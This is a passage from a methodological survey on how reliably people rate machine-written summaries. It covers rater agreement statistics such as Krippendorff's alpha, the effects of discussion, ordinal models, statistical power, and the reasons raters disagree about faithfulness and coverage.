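SummEval shows most clearly that raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary on all four dimensions, following the same instructions. The summaries came from 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, each run on the same 100 news articles, for a total of 12,800 sets of scores.

Agreement within a group of raters is not enough to justify choosing that group. In Fabbri and colleagues' study, the crowd workers agreed with each other more than the experts did (alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts), but the two groups' average scores for each summary were almost uncorrelated.

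The crowd workers also barely distinguished between the four dimensions, which Fabbri and colleagues suggest is a halo effect. For one clear and accurate summary about the palace guard, the experts gave 5.0 on all four dimensions, while the crowd's averages ran from 3.4 to 3.8. Another summary of the same story claimed that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency (faithfulness) but 4.7 for fluency. The crowd gave it 3.4 for both, and rated it higher for relevance than the first summary. They also gave it a slightly higher consistency score than the accurate summary that repeated "camera", apparently because they mistook the repetition for a factual error.

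These examples support the experts, although the near-zero correlation may exaggerate the difference between the groups. Most systems averaged above 4.8 for consistency in the experts' final scores, and when one group gives nearly everything a 5, there is little variation for the other group's scores to match.

Iskender and colleagues got much better results from crowd workers, whose scores for 50 summaries of customer-service forum posts had moderate to very strong correlations with experts' scores. Several differences from SummEval could explain this. The workers had passed a test, 24 of them scored each summary instead of five, and the researchers had chosen summaries to range from very bad to very good. The summaries also consisted of sentences people had copied from the posts, so they were unlikely to contain hallucinations, and nobody rated faithfulness. The study supports trusting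 a large crowd to rate repetition and usefulness, but it doesn't show that crowd workers can detect invented content.

The number of raters made a large difference to how consistent the scores were. Iskender and colleagues repeatedly drew three of the 24 workers at random for each summary and compared their average scores with those from an earlier group of three. The correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75, depending on which workers were drawn. When they split the 24 workers into two groups of 12, the groups' scores for non-redundancy correlated at about 0.80 on average. They recommend around ten crowd workers per summary, while the 2026 study used three. Its stricter selection may compensate, since raters chosen for their similarity to an expert vary less, but the result would then depend more on that expert.

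### Scoring again after seeing other people's scores

In a second round, SummEval's three experts reviewed summaries on which any two of their scores differed by more than two points. If two scores were within a point of each other, as with 5, 5 and 2, the expert who gave the third had to check it. If there was no clear outlier, as with 5, 3 and 1, all three looked again. They could see one another's first-round scores and discussed contested cases. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, and the experts still differed most on relevance and coherence.

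Two studies of product summaries used a stricter rule, under which three raters discussed a summary whenever two of their scores differed by two points or more, until all three scores were within one point. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024), three master's students rated summaries of Amazon reviews, most of them by models from 2024 or earlier. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025), three experienced raters scored summaries that combined reviews with product specifications, written by 14 LLMs including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. The table shows alpha before and after discussion. Neither study scored conciseness separately, but the 2024 study penalised redundancy under relevance.

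| Dimension | 2024 study: before | 2024 study: after | 2025 study: before | 2025 study: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Aspect coverage (whether the summary includes the main topics) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Average of all seven dimensions | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Raters have good reason to discuss their scores, because people press the wrong button, overlook a sentence or forget a definition. If one rater gives a summary a 2 for faithfulness because the battery life it states seems invented, and another points to the review that mentions it, the first rater should change the score. The new score is better because it takes into account evidence the rater had missed. Such corrections are probably common for faithfulness, since raters can settle many disputes by looking at the source.

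Other disagreements can't be settled by checking the source. Two people can read the same reviews and differ over whether a remark about the packaging belongs in the summary. Under the rule in the two product studies, they couldn't keep scores of 5 and 3. At least one of them had to change their score, perhaps because the other's argument was convincing or because the other was more senior or more stubborn. Large gaps usually lower alpha the most, so a rule that forbids them will raise it whatever the reason for the change. SummEval's experts only had to look again and could keep their scores, but Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the other scores could have pulled them towards the average.

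Revised scores also provide less independent evidence. Three 5s given separately are three pieces of evidence, but they are closer to one if two of the raters first gave the summary a 3 and changed their minds after hearing from the third. The first-round alphas of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.70 are therefore the better guide to how consistently people can apply these scales on their own. The revised scores may still be the better estimate of quality, particularly for faithfulness, so it makes sense to publish both.

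Iskender and colleagues view discussion more favourably. Their two experts, both master's students in linguistics, met to discuss their differences. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters that is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. After the meetings, kappa rose from −0.01 to 0.52 for non-redundancy and from −0.04 to 0.57 for informativeness. The researchers warn that such meetings naturally make ratings converge, but they still conclude that experts need the meetings to rate reliably.

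Iskender and colleagues' own data give some reason to doubt that the meetings gave their two experts a common standard. After discussing the first 50 summaries, the experts scored 27 more, this time made by a program that picks out sentences automatically. If they had shared a standard, they should have agreed better on the new batch before discussing it. Kappa rose from 0.25 to 0.78 for focus, but it was lower than in the first batch on five of the nine measures, including overall quality and non-redundancy. The second batch was small, and the researchers think machine-made summaries were harder to judge because they read unnaturally. Still, the experts seem to have agreed mainly about the particular summaries they had discussed.

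It is fairer to hold discussions before the ratings that count. Raters could argue over a practice set, write down what they decided, and then score new summaries without seeing one another's answers. Iskender and colleagues planned to do part of this by adding the criteria from their meetings to the instructions for later raters. If agreement on the new summaries is still high, the raters have learned a standard that other people could learn too.

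## From individual ratings to scores, agreement figures and significance

Raters produce thousands of separate scores. Researchers usually publish only an average for each model on each dimension, an agreement figure, and perhaps a significance test. Each of these depends on assumptions that can change the result.

### Averaging over raters and summaries

In their 2026 comparison of human and model summaries, Liu and colleagues average the three raters' scores for each summary and then average over the summaries. Suppose a model writes three summaries. If the raters give the first one 5, 5 and 4 for faithfulness, its score is 4.67. If the other two score 4.33 and 3, the model's score is 4.0.

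Averaging doesn't always remove differences in strictness. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues, 2026), five physicians scored 20 doctor-written hospital discharge summaries. The strictest physician gave an average of 74.8% of the maximum and the most lenient gave 87.3%, a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale. This didn't distort comparisons between documents because every physician scored all 20. But if the most lenient physician had scored one model's summaries and the strictest had scored another's, the first model would have gained about half a point from the difference in strictness alone. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by having each rater score all six summaries of a source.

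An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Suppose one model gets a 5 for faithfulness on 60% of its summaries and a 4 on the rest, while another gets a 5 on 90% and a 1 on the rest. Both average 4.6. By the anchors on the 2026 instruction sheet, the first model makes small slips at worst, but one in ten of the second model's summaries contains several wrong or unverifiable claims.

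The median, or middle score, doesn't distinguish the models here because it is 5 for both. It's better to publish how many summaries got each score. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) does this for notes that emergency doctors pass on to the next team. For correctness, the LLM's notes averaged 4.52 and the physicians' notes 4.90, with a median of 5 for both. The counts show that 13 of the 150 ratings of the LLM's notes were 3s, compared with 2 of 150 for the physicians' notes, and that neither group got a 1 or a 2. A hospital would probably learn more from those counts than from the 0.38-point difference in averages.

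### Treating the score points as equally spaced

Likert ratings are ordinal, so their order is known but the distances between them are not. Averaging them treats the step from 5 to 4 as equal to the step from 2 to 1, which the anchors do not guarantee. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that five ordered categories would carry the same information if their labels were 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41.

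The choice of labels can determine which model scores higher. If a summary full of false claims counted as −5 instead of 1, the second model above would average 4.0, while the first would still average 4.6.

Ordinal models avoid this assumption. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, describe a version in which each rating comes from an underlying quality that varies continuously. On a five-point scale, four thresholds divide this quality into five scores. The probability that a rating is *c* or lower is

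P(score ≤ *c*) = Φ(τ*c* − *q*)

where τ*c* is the threshold between *c* and the next score up, *q* is the model's average quality, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −1.5, −1 and 0. A model with an average quality of 0 gets a 5 half the time and a 4 about 34% of the time. A model with an average quality of 0.5 gets a 5 about 69% of the time and a 4 about 24% of the time. In practice, the researcher estimates both the thresholds and the difference between the models from the ratings, so the spacing of the scores comes from the data.

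Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue for models of this kind because the usual methods can misrepresent ordinal data without a reliable warning sign. According to Syiem and Velloso's summary of the evidence, these methods can find differences that don't exist, miss real ones, and reverse the order of two groups.

Howcroft and Rieser tested how much this matters by simulating ratings, using values estimated from real evaluations of computer-written text. An ordinal model with 50 texts detected differences about as well as a standard linear model with 100. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model, since the simulated ratings also came from an ordinal model.

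Some statisticians reply that ordinary averages and tests have worked well in decades of studies, even with Likert data. This is more reassuring when scores are spread over the middle of the scale than when most are 5s, as is common for faithfulness. Ordinal models are still rare. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that only 10 of the 594 analyses of ordinal data used one.

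Even some tests considered suitable for ordinal data assume equal steps between ratings. Liu and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed. But the test subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences, as Syiem and Velloso note, so it treats a drop from 5 to 4 as equal to a drop from 2 to 1.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

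Two raters who give nearly everything a 5 will agree most of the time even if neither reads the source. Krippendorff's alpha therefore compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

The observed disagreement, D<sub>o</sub>, is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same summary. The expected disagreement, D<sub>e</sub>, is the average squared difference between any two scores in the set, regardless of which summaries they belong to. If scores for the same summary are as far apart as scores drawn at random, D<sub>o</sub> equals D<sub>e</sub> and alpha is 0.

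The table shows two sets of five summaries, each scored by two raters. In both sets, the raters differ by one point on one summary and agree on the other four.

| | Varied summaries | Nearly perfect summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4), (5,4) | (5,5), (5,5), (5,5), (5,5), (5,4) |
| Observed disagreement | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 169/45 = 3.76 | 9/45 = 0.20 |
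| Alpha | 0.95 | 0 |

Ten scores form 45 pairs. For the varied summaries, the squared differences within these pairs add up to 169. For the nearly perfect ones, only the nine pairs that pair the single 4 with a 5 differ, each by one point, so the total is 9. Liu and colleagues use Krippendorff's ordinal version of alpha, which measures the distance between two scores by how many of the ratings lie between them. Here it gives the same results to two decimal places.

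Rating more summaries doesn't necessarily raise alpha. If two raters score 100 summaries and the only score below 5 is one rater's 3, alpha is still 0, even though they agree on 99 summaries. If the other rater had also given that summary a 3, alpha would be 1. If each rater instead marks down a different summary, alpha falls below 0. For example, it is −0.125 if there are five summaries and each rater gives a 4 to a different one and 5 to the rest.

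### What a low alpha can mean

This happens with real ratings too. In the study by Bentheim and colleagues, the discharge summaries scored highest for language and clarity, with an average of 86.8%. Alpha for those ratings was only 0.02, but Gwet's AC2, an agreement statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided scores, was 0.88. For medical content, where the scores were lower, alpha was 0.49 and AC2 was 0.72. The physicians' agreement about language was therefore the highest by AC2 and the lowest by alpha.

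*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a Cohen's kappa of −0.11 for the form of the summaries, even though the two sets of ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was 0.91 for a count of cited reasons, which varied much more. Ratings of students' research proposals in *Exposía* (2026) follow the same pattern, with alpha at or below zero for some rare errors despite high raw agreement.

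A low alpha can also come from one rater being stricter than the others, and the strict rater isn't always wrong. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had two resident doctors score each of GPT-4o's summaries of 31 calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. The scores averaged 4.6 and matched exactly 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.19.

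One doctor rated all five summaries with the worst agreement and usually gave lower scores than the other rater. This doctor left thorough comments about missing information, timing errors and unsupported inferences. The comments don't suggest carelessness, although the low scores could still be wrong.

A low alpha for faithfulness may mean that the raters were careless, or that errors were rare and the raters didn't all catch the same ones. To tell which, a reader needs the distribution of scores and the share of exact matches, and ideally someone should recheck the disputed summaries against the source. Raw agreement alone isn't enough, because two raters who give every summary a 5 agree perfectly.

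### Individual summaries and system rankings

Alpha measures agreement about individual summaries, but someone choosing between two models needs to know whether a new group of raters, scoring summaries of new sources, would rank the models the same way.

Split-half reliability estimates how consistent systems' average scores are across different raters and sources. Steen and Markert randomly divided their ratings into two halves with no raters or sources in common, calculated each system's average score in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the correlations.

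When raters judged the coherence and repetition of news summaries by systems from 2017 to 2020, alpha was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on which quality they rated and how, but split-half reliability was 0.91 to 0.98. The raters often disagreed about individual summaries, but much of that disagreement averaged out. If individual ratings of a system vary around its true score with a standard deviation of one point, the average of 100 independent ratings has a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

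These high figures partly depend on which systems were compared. There were only five sets of summaries, including the human-written ones, and their average coherence ranged from 3.52 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Gaps that large make it easy to get the same order twice. With five similar models, split-half reliability could be much lower even if the raters were just as careful.

High split-half reliability also doesn't guarantee that the rating of a single summary is reliable. A hospital could be confident that one model is more faithful on average and still not know whether to trust a rater's score of 3 for a particular patient's summary.

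### When ratings are not independent

The calculation with 100 ratings works only if they are independent, and in most summarization studies they aren't. Suppose a rater prefers short sentences, and one of two equally good models writes shorter ones. She may give that model higher scores on all 100 sources. Those 100 comparisons mostly reflect one preference, but an ordinary significance test treats them as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

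Scoring more sources doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few raters. If raters' preferences between the two models vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average preference of three raters has a standard error of 0.3/√3, or about 0.17 points, whether they score 100 sources or 10,000. With 60 raters, it falls to about 0.04.

Ratings for the same source also depend on one another. If a model misreads one article badly, three raters may all give the summary a 2. Those ratings are good evidence that the summary is poor, but they cover only one example of how the model handles an article.

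Steen and Markert measured how many false positives this causes. They fitted a statistical model to their own ratings, changed it so that all systems were equally good, and used it to simulate studies with 100 sources and three ratings per summary. A test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of such studies. When the same three raters scored everything, the standard tests found a difference in about 40%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about three percentage points above 5%.

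Researchers can address the problem with a mixed-effects model. The version that Steen and Markert recommend estimates how strict each rater is, which systems each rater prefers, how hard each source is, and which systems do well on it. Researchers can then test whether the difference between systems is larger than this variation would explain. The model can also be ordinal, which avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal. Alternatively, researchers can give separate groups of raters separate blocks of sources, average the scores within each block, and run an ordinary test on the block averages.

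Neither solution was common in the 95 evaluations from 2017 to 2019 that Steen and Markert surveyed. In 47 of them, the researchers reported no significance test. Only 26 fully described who rated what, so readers of the others can't work out how serious the problem might be.

The 2026 study by Liu and colleagues has the same weakness in a milder form. Their test pairs the human and model scores for each source, which accounts for differences between sources but not for raters who scored many sources. With 167 qualified raters and 1,820 sources, no three raters' preferences could decide the result. The test also pools all five collections, so EU legal documents, which make up 720 of the sources (about 40%), have the most influence on whether a difference is significant.

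Steen and Markert found that, for comparing systems, a fixed budget is better spent on more sources than on repeated ratings of the same summaries. Iskender and colleagues' advice to use about ten crowd workers per summary serves a different purpose. Ten ratings give a better estimate of one summary's quality, but they usually reveal less about the model than single ratings of summaries from ten sources. However, alpha can't be calculated when each summary has only one rating, so it makes sense to collect repeated ratings for at least a small sample.

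### How many sources are enough

A study can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real one exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.80.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) estimated statistical power with RoSE, a large collection of human evaluations of summarization systems from 2022 or earlier. RoSE's raters checked which facts from a human-written reference summary appeared in each system's summary, instead of giving Likert ratings. The researchers grouped pairs of systems by the difference between their ROUGE scores.

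When two systems were only one or two ROUGE points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 news articles, meaning that a study of that size would miss the difference about four times out of five. With 500 articles, power was about 0.50. Samples of 50 to 100 articles, typical at the time, reached a power of 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart.

These numbers don't apply directly to Likert ratings. RoSE's raters answered narrower questions and agreed fairly well, with an alpha of about 0.75, so Likert ratings probably need at least as many sources.

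Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated Likert ratings of computer-written text. With three raters and 100 items, the most common design at a major 2019 conference, a study had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when ratings varied little, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

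Steen and Markert surveyed 95 evaluations, and in 76 of them raters scored summaries of fewer than 100 sources. If such a study finds no significant difference in faithfulness between two models, the models may be equally faithful, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if other raters, or the same raters on another day, would give similar scores. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Raters can agree and still measure the wrong thing, as SummEval's crowd workers apparently did when they mistook repetition for factual error.

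The PDSQI-9, a form for rating summaries of patients' medical notes, is one of the few rating forms for LLM summaries that have been tested for both. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a team at the University of Wisconsin and other institutions developed it. The form covers nine qualities, including whether a summary is accurate, thorough and succinct, which roughly correspond to faithfulness, coverage and conciseness.

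The team generated summaries for 200 patients, half with GPT-4o and half with two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B. To get a wide range of quality, they told the smaller models to make mistakes, such as inventing or omitting information, and gave GPT-4o a random mixture of good and bad instructions. Seven physicians scored the summaries after a training session and practice cases.

The study's main reliability figure is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867, while its alpha is only 0.575. An ICC measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between summaries. The version used here measures the reliability of the five physicians' average score and ignores differences in their strictness. Alpha measures how well individual physicians agree.

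| Quality | Alpha | ICC for the average of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Thorough | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Succinct | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Averaging explains most of the gap between the two reliability figures. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *r* of one rater: *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For accuracy, five raters with a reliability of 0.394 each give 5 × 0.394 / (1 + 4 × 0.394), or about 0.76, close to the reported 0.79. A hospital that plans to have one physician check each summary should therefore use the single-rater figure.

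Accuracy scores were also lopsided, with a median of 5 even though half the summaries came from models told to make mistakes. The researchers note that uneven distributions affected the reliability figures, so the low alpha for accuracy may partly be due to the problem shown in the worked example, which better models would probably make worse.

To test the form's validity, the team compared its scores for GPT-4o's summaries from error-free instructions with those for the smaller models' summaries from error-prone ones, and the scores differed clearly (p < 0.001). As the researchers expected, summaries of longer notes also scored lower for thoroughness and succinctness, although the correlations were modest (−0.31 and −0.20). A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found that accuracy was almost entirely in its own group. This is some evidence against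 a strong halo effect, because if raters had scored from a general impression of each summary, accuracy would have risen and fallen with the other scores.

The comparison of good and bad summaries was an easy test, however, because the two groups differed in both the model and the instructions, and so probably in almost every quality. A form could pass even if its accuracy score mostly reflected how well organized the summary was. The researchers also found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians (p = 0.187), but that comparison covered only 48 evaluations and could easily have missed a modest difference.

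A harder test would be to add one false sentence to each of a set of good summaries and change nothing else. If the faithfulness score fell while the coverage and conciseness scores barely moved, there would be much better reason to treat the faithfulness score as a measure of hallucination.

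## Why raters disagree about the same summary

Suppose three people rate the faithfulness of a summary of the factory fire as 5, 4 and 2. The first may have missed an error that the other two noticed, and those two may disagree about how serious it is. The table lists eight common reasons for disagreements like this and the dimension each probably affects most.

| Reason | Dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
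| Different views of what matters | coverage | One rater wants the summary to name the factory's owner and another doesn't |
| Different thresholds for severity | faithfulness | One rater deducts one point for a wrong weekday and another deducts three |
| Private use of the scale | all three | One rater never gives a 5 |
| Writing style | faithfulness | A confident sentence about faulty wiring persuades a rater not to check it |
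| Spillover between dimensions | faithfulness | A rater annoyed by repetition also lowers the faithfulness score |
| Comparison with other summaries | conciseness | A summary seems wordy only because the one before it was shorter |
| Background knowledge | faithfulness | Only a rater who knows about fires notices a misused term |
| Fatigue | faithfulness | A rater checks every date in the first summary and none in the twentieth |

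### What matters in the source

Two raters can find the same ten facts in an article and disagree about which five belong in the summary, so we might expect raters to agree least on coverage. SummEval's ratings of older news summaries fit that expectation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) reports an alpha for these ratings of 0.41 for relevance (coverage) and 0.80 for consistency (faithfulness). Some of the disagreement about relevance may have been about repetition, which counted towards the same score.

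By contrast, in the 2026 comparison of human and model summaries by Liu and colleagues, alpha for informativeness (coverage) ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and was the highest of the four dimensions, or tied for highest, in four of the five collections. Conciseness had the lowest alpha in four of the five. The qualification test may have selected raters who shared the expert's view of what mattered. The summaries may also have differed more in coverage than in conciseness, which would raise alpha for coverage.

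Raters may also disagree because they haven't been told what the summary is for. Liu and colleagues argue in the InstruSum paper that unless someone specifies what the reader needs, an article has many good summaries and there is no clear basis for comparing them. But even with specific requests, such as one for the history of a gold mine in bullet points, alpha was only 0.22 when raters ranked summaries by missing information and 0.19 when they ranked them by irrelevant information. Raters given the gold mine request still have to decide which events matter.

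Raters seem to agree more when the questions are narrower. For *MAPLE* (2026), a collection of medical summaries, annotators selected the sentences in an article that dealt with one of 16 aspects, and their average kappa was 0.80. That figure is high partly because the researchers counted cases where both annotators selected nothing as perfect agreement.

Researchers can also avoid asking raters to decide for themselves which facts matter. Under the guidelines in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, raters see one fact at a time and say whether the reference summary's writer thought it was worth recording. They answer yes or no with a one-line reason, adding "borderline" if they are torn. This probably removes a lot of disagreement, but only by adopting one writer's view of what mattered, and someone else at the same meeting might have recorded different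 things.

### How serious an error is

Raters can agree that a sentence is wrong and still give the summary different faithfulness scores. Many benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but a rater may be satisfied if the source supports most of them. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) looked for this difference in four collections that have one yes-or-no faithfulness label for each summary. They had five small and mid-sized open models judge every sentence, then scored each summary both by the strict rule that every sentence must be supported and by the average of the judgments. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one gets 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average. The average matched the existing labels better for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five models on the other two.

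If a model wrongly flags one sentence, the summary's strict score drops to 0 but its average score drops only a little. Such mistakes could make averaging look better than it is, so the researchers checked a sample of sentences by hand and concluded that the models were accurate enough for the comparison. They also looked for errors in summaries labeled "faithful". In AggreFact-Other, a mixed collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of these summaries. A reviewer checked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and confirmed that 22 were unsupported. In the collection of CNN and Daily Mail summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence in only 2% of the summaries labeled "faithful".

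These labels don't show whether raters missed the errors or noticed and accepted them. If some raters apply a strict rule and others a lenient one, they will disagree even when they find the same errors.

Raters can also disagree about whether a summary has a problem at all, not just about how strictly to score it. In *LOOMSUM* (2026), which covers summaries of long documents with tables, three raters completed a yes-or-no checklist before choosing each score from 1 to 5. On the dimension with the best agreement, all three gave the same score 74.8% of the time and were within one point of each other 80.6% of the time. The highest and lowest scores therefore differed by exactly one point for about 6% of items and by two or more for about 19%. If the raters had mainly differed in strictness, one-point gaps should have been more common, so they probably disagreed about whether there was a problem.

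### Ratings compared with forced choices

Some raters almost never give a 5, while others start at 5 and deduct points for each error. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Tang, Fabbri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people judge faithfulness more reliably without a rating scale. The study used 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and four systems from 2019 and 2020 (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) summarized every article. CNN/Daily Mail summaries typically have three sentences, and XSum summaries have one.

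Three crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5, with only the labels "Very Poor" to "Very Good" to guide them. Tang and colleagues also collected judgments by best-worst scaling, in which a rater sees a small set of summaries and picks only the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as the best of four summaries and D as the worst, those two choices determine five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

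*Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) uses a simple way to turn these choices into scores. It subtracts the number of times raters picked an item as the worst from the number of times they picked it as the best, then divides the result by the number of times the item appeared. If two of the three raters who see a summary pick it as the best and none picks it as the worst, it scores 2/3.

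Tang and colleagues also tried a ten-point scale and a version of best-worst scaling in which raters scored the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. The table shows alpha for individual summaries and split-half reliability for the systems' average scores.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail: alpha | CNN/Daily Mail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
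| Likert, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Likert, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with gap score | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The five-point scale did badly on CNN/Daily Mail because the summaries were so similar. The four systems' average ratings ranged from 3.86 to 4.02, and three were within 0.03 points of each other. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. Even if all the ratings were independent, averages from half of the data (150 ratings per system) would have a standard error of about 0.08 points, so the order of those three systems was largely due to chance.

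On XSum, BERTSUM averaged 2.79 and the other three systems averaged between 3.29 and 3.43. Two groups of raters can easily agree that one system is much worse than the rest. With only four systems, one such outlier is enough to produce a high correlation, so the correlation of 0.93 doesn't show that raters could reliably separate the other three.

Best-worst scaling was more reliable on CNN/Daily Mail because raters couldn't give every summary a 4. But Tang and colleagues told them to choose even if all the summaries seemed equally consistent with the article. A rater who sees four faithful summaries may pick the clumsiest as the worst, and others who dislike clumsy writing will agree. Some of the extra reliability could come from this shared taste in style. Best-worst scaling also can't show how often a system hallucinates, since the best of four bad summaries scores the same as the best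 of four good ones. It may not suit every dimension either, since Steen and Markert found in their earlier experiments that ranking was more reliable than Likert ratings for coherence but less reliable for repetition.

With the five-point scale, the three raters did not agree unanimously on a score for 88% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. Three people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would disagree on 96%. With a ten-point scale, the disagreement rate rose to 96% for both collections even though alpha improved, because a longer scale leaves more room for small differences. The disagreement rate is therefore a poor measure for comparing scales.

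Tang and colleagues also measured how much raters' score ranges overlapped. If one rater's scores run from 2 to 4 and another's from 3 to 5, the ranges share one of the three points they cover together, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was higher on XSum (0.88), where the summaries varied more, than on CNN/Daily Mail (0.67).

Raters also disagreed with themselves. When 43 workers repeated 860 of their judgments a week later, their scores on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. Two scores picked at random from 1 to 5 would differ by 1.6 points on average, so a rater's first score was a fairly weak guide to the second. Differences between raters in expertise or in what they need from a summary can't explain this, because the same person judged the same summary both times.

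The ten-point scale improved every figure in the table, but only modestly. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and found that people's scores matched those of LLM judges most closely on the 0-to-5 scale. The same scale may not produce the closest agreement among human raters.

Nobody appears to have repeated Tang and colleagues' comparison with current models. The closest parallel is *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), in which three people rated 100 answers from a system that looks up documents before it responds. Faithfulness averaged 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. The raters' average scores still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with an LLM judge's, so they weren't purely random. In the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, carefully selected raters agreed well on Likert scores for summaries mostly written by current models, with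 much higher alphas, but that study didn't include best-worst scaling.

### Confident wording

A rater may not check a sentence that sounds right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this with five models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had the models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and added hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked whether each output contained particular types of error, and the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves as a reference. The table shows the share of outputs with each type of error, excluding refusals.

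| Style | Inconsistent with the request: crowd | Inconsistent with the request: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd | Factually wrong: researchers | Repetitive: crowd | Repetitive: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

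As the wording became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. In the assertive outputs, the researchers found factual errors about eleven times as often as the crowd workers did. The crowd workers also had more trouble spotting repetition in assertive text. The same pattern held for inconsistency with the request, which is the closest match to faithfulness because, for a summary, it includes misrepresenting the article.

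The results combine all three tasks, and the crowd workers gave yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell how much assertive wording would change a Likert rating of a summary. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and they checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so the 10.5% for repetition is about six outputs. Still, the gap for factual errors is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

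Confident wording can cause disagreement only if at least one rater still checks the summary. If it leads all three raters to skip a check, they may all give the summary a 5, and measured agreement will be very high.

### Spillover and comparison

Hosking and colleagues also included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. These outputs are irrelevant, but they shouldn't be more likely to state falsehoods or contradict themselves. The crowd workers still marked both errors more often in these outputs. They didn't mark more repetition, so they could judge some qualities separately. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors, which would be the same halo effect that Fabbri and colleagues suspected in SummEval's crowd scores.

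Asking raters about fewer qualities may improve agreement. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected ratings of news summaries by GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 in eight languages. When they tried SummEval's four dimensions, agreement was close to zero, and they concluded that raters struggled to tell the dimensions apart. They then used only coherence and completeness (coverage), each rated from 1 to 4. Average alpha was 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness.

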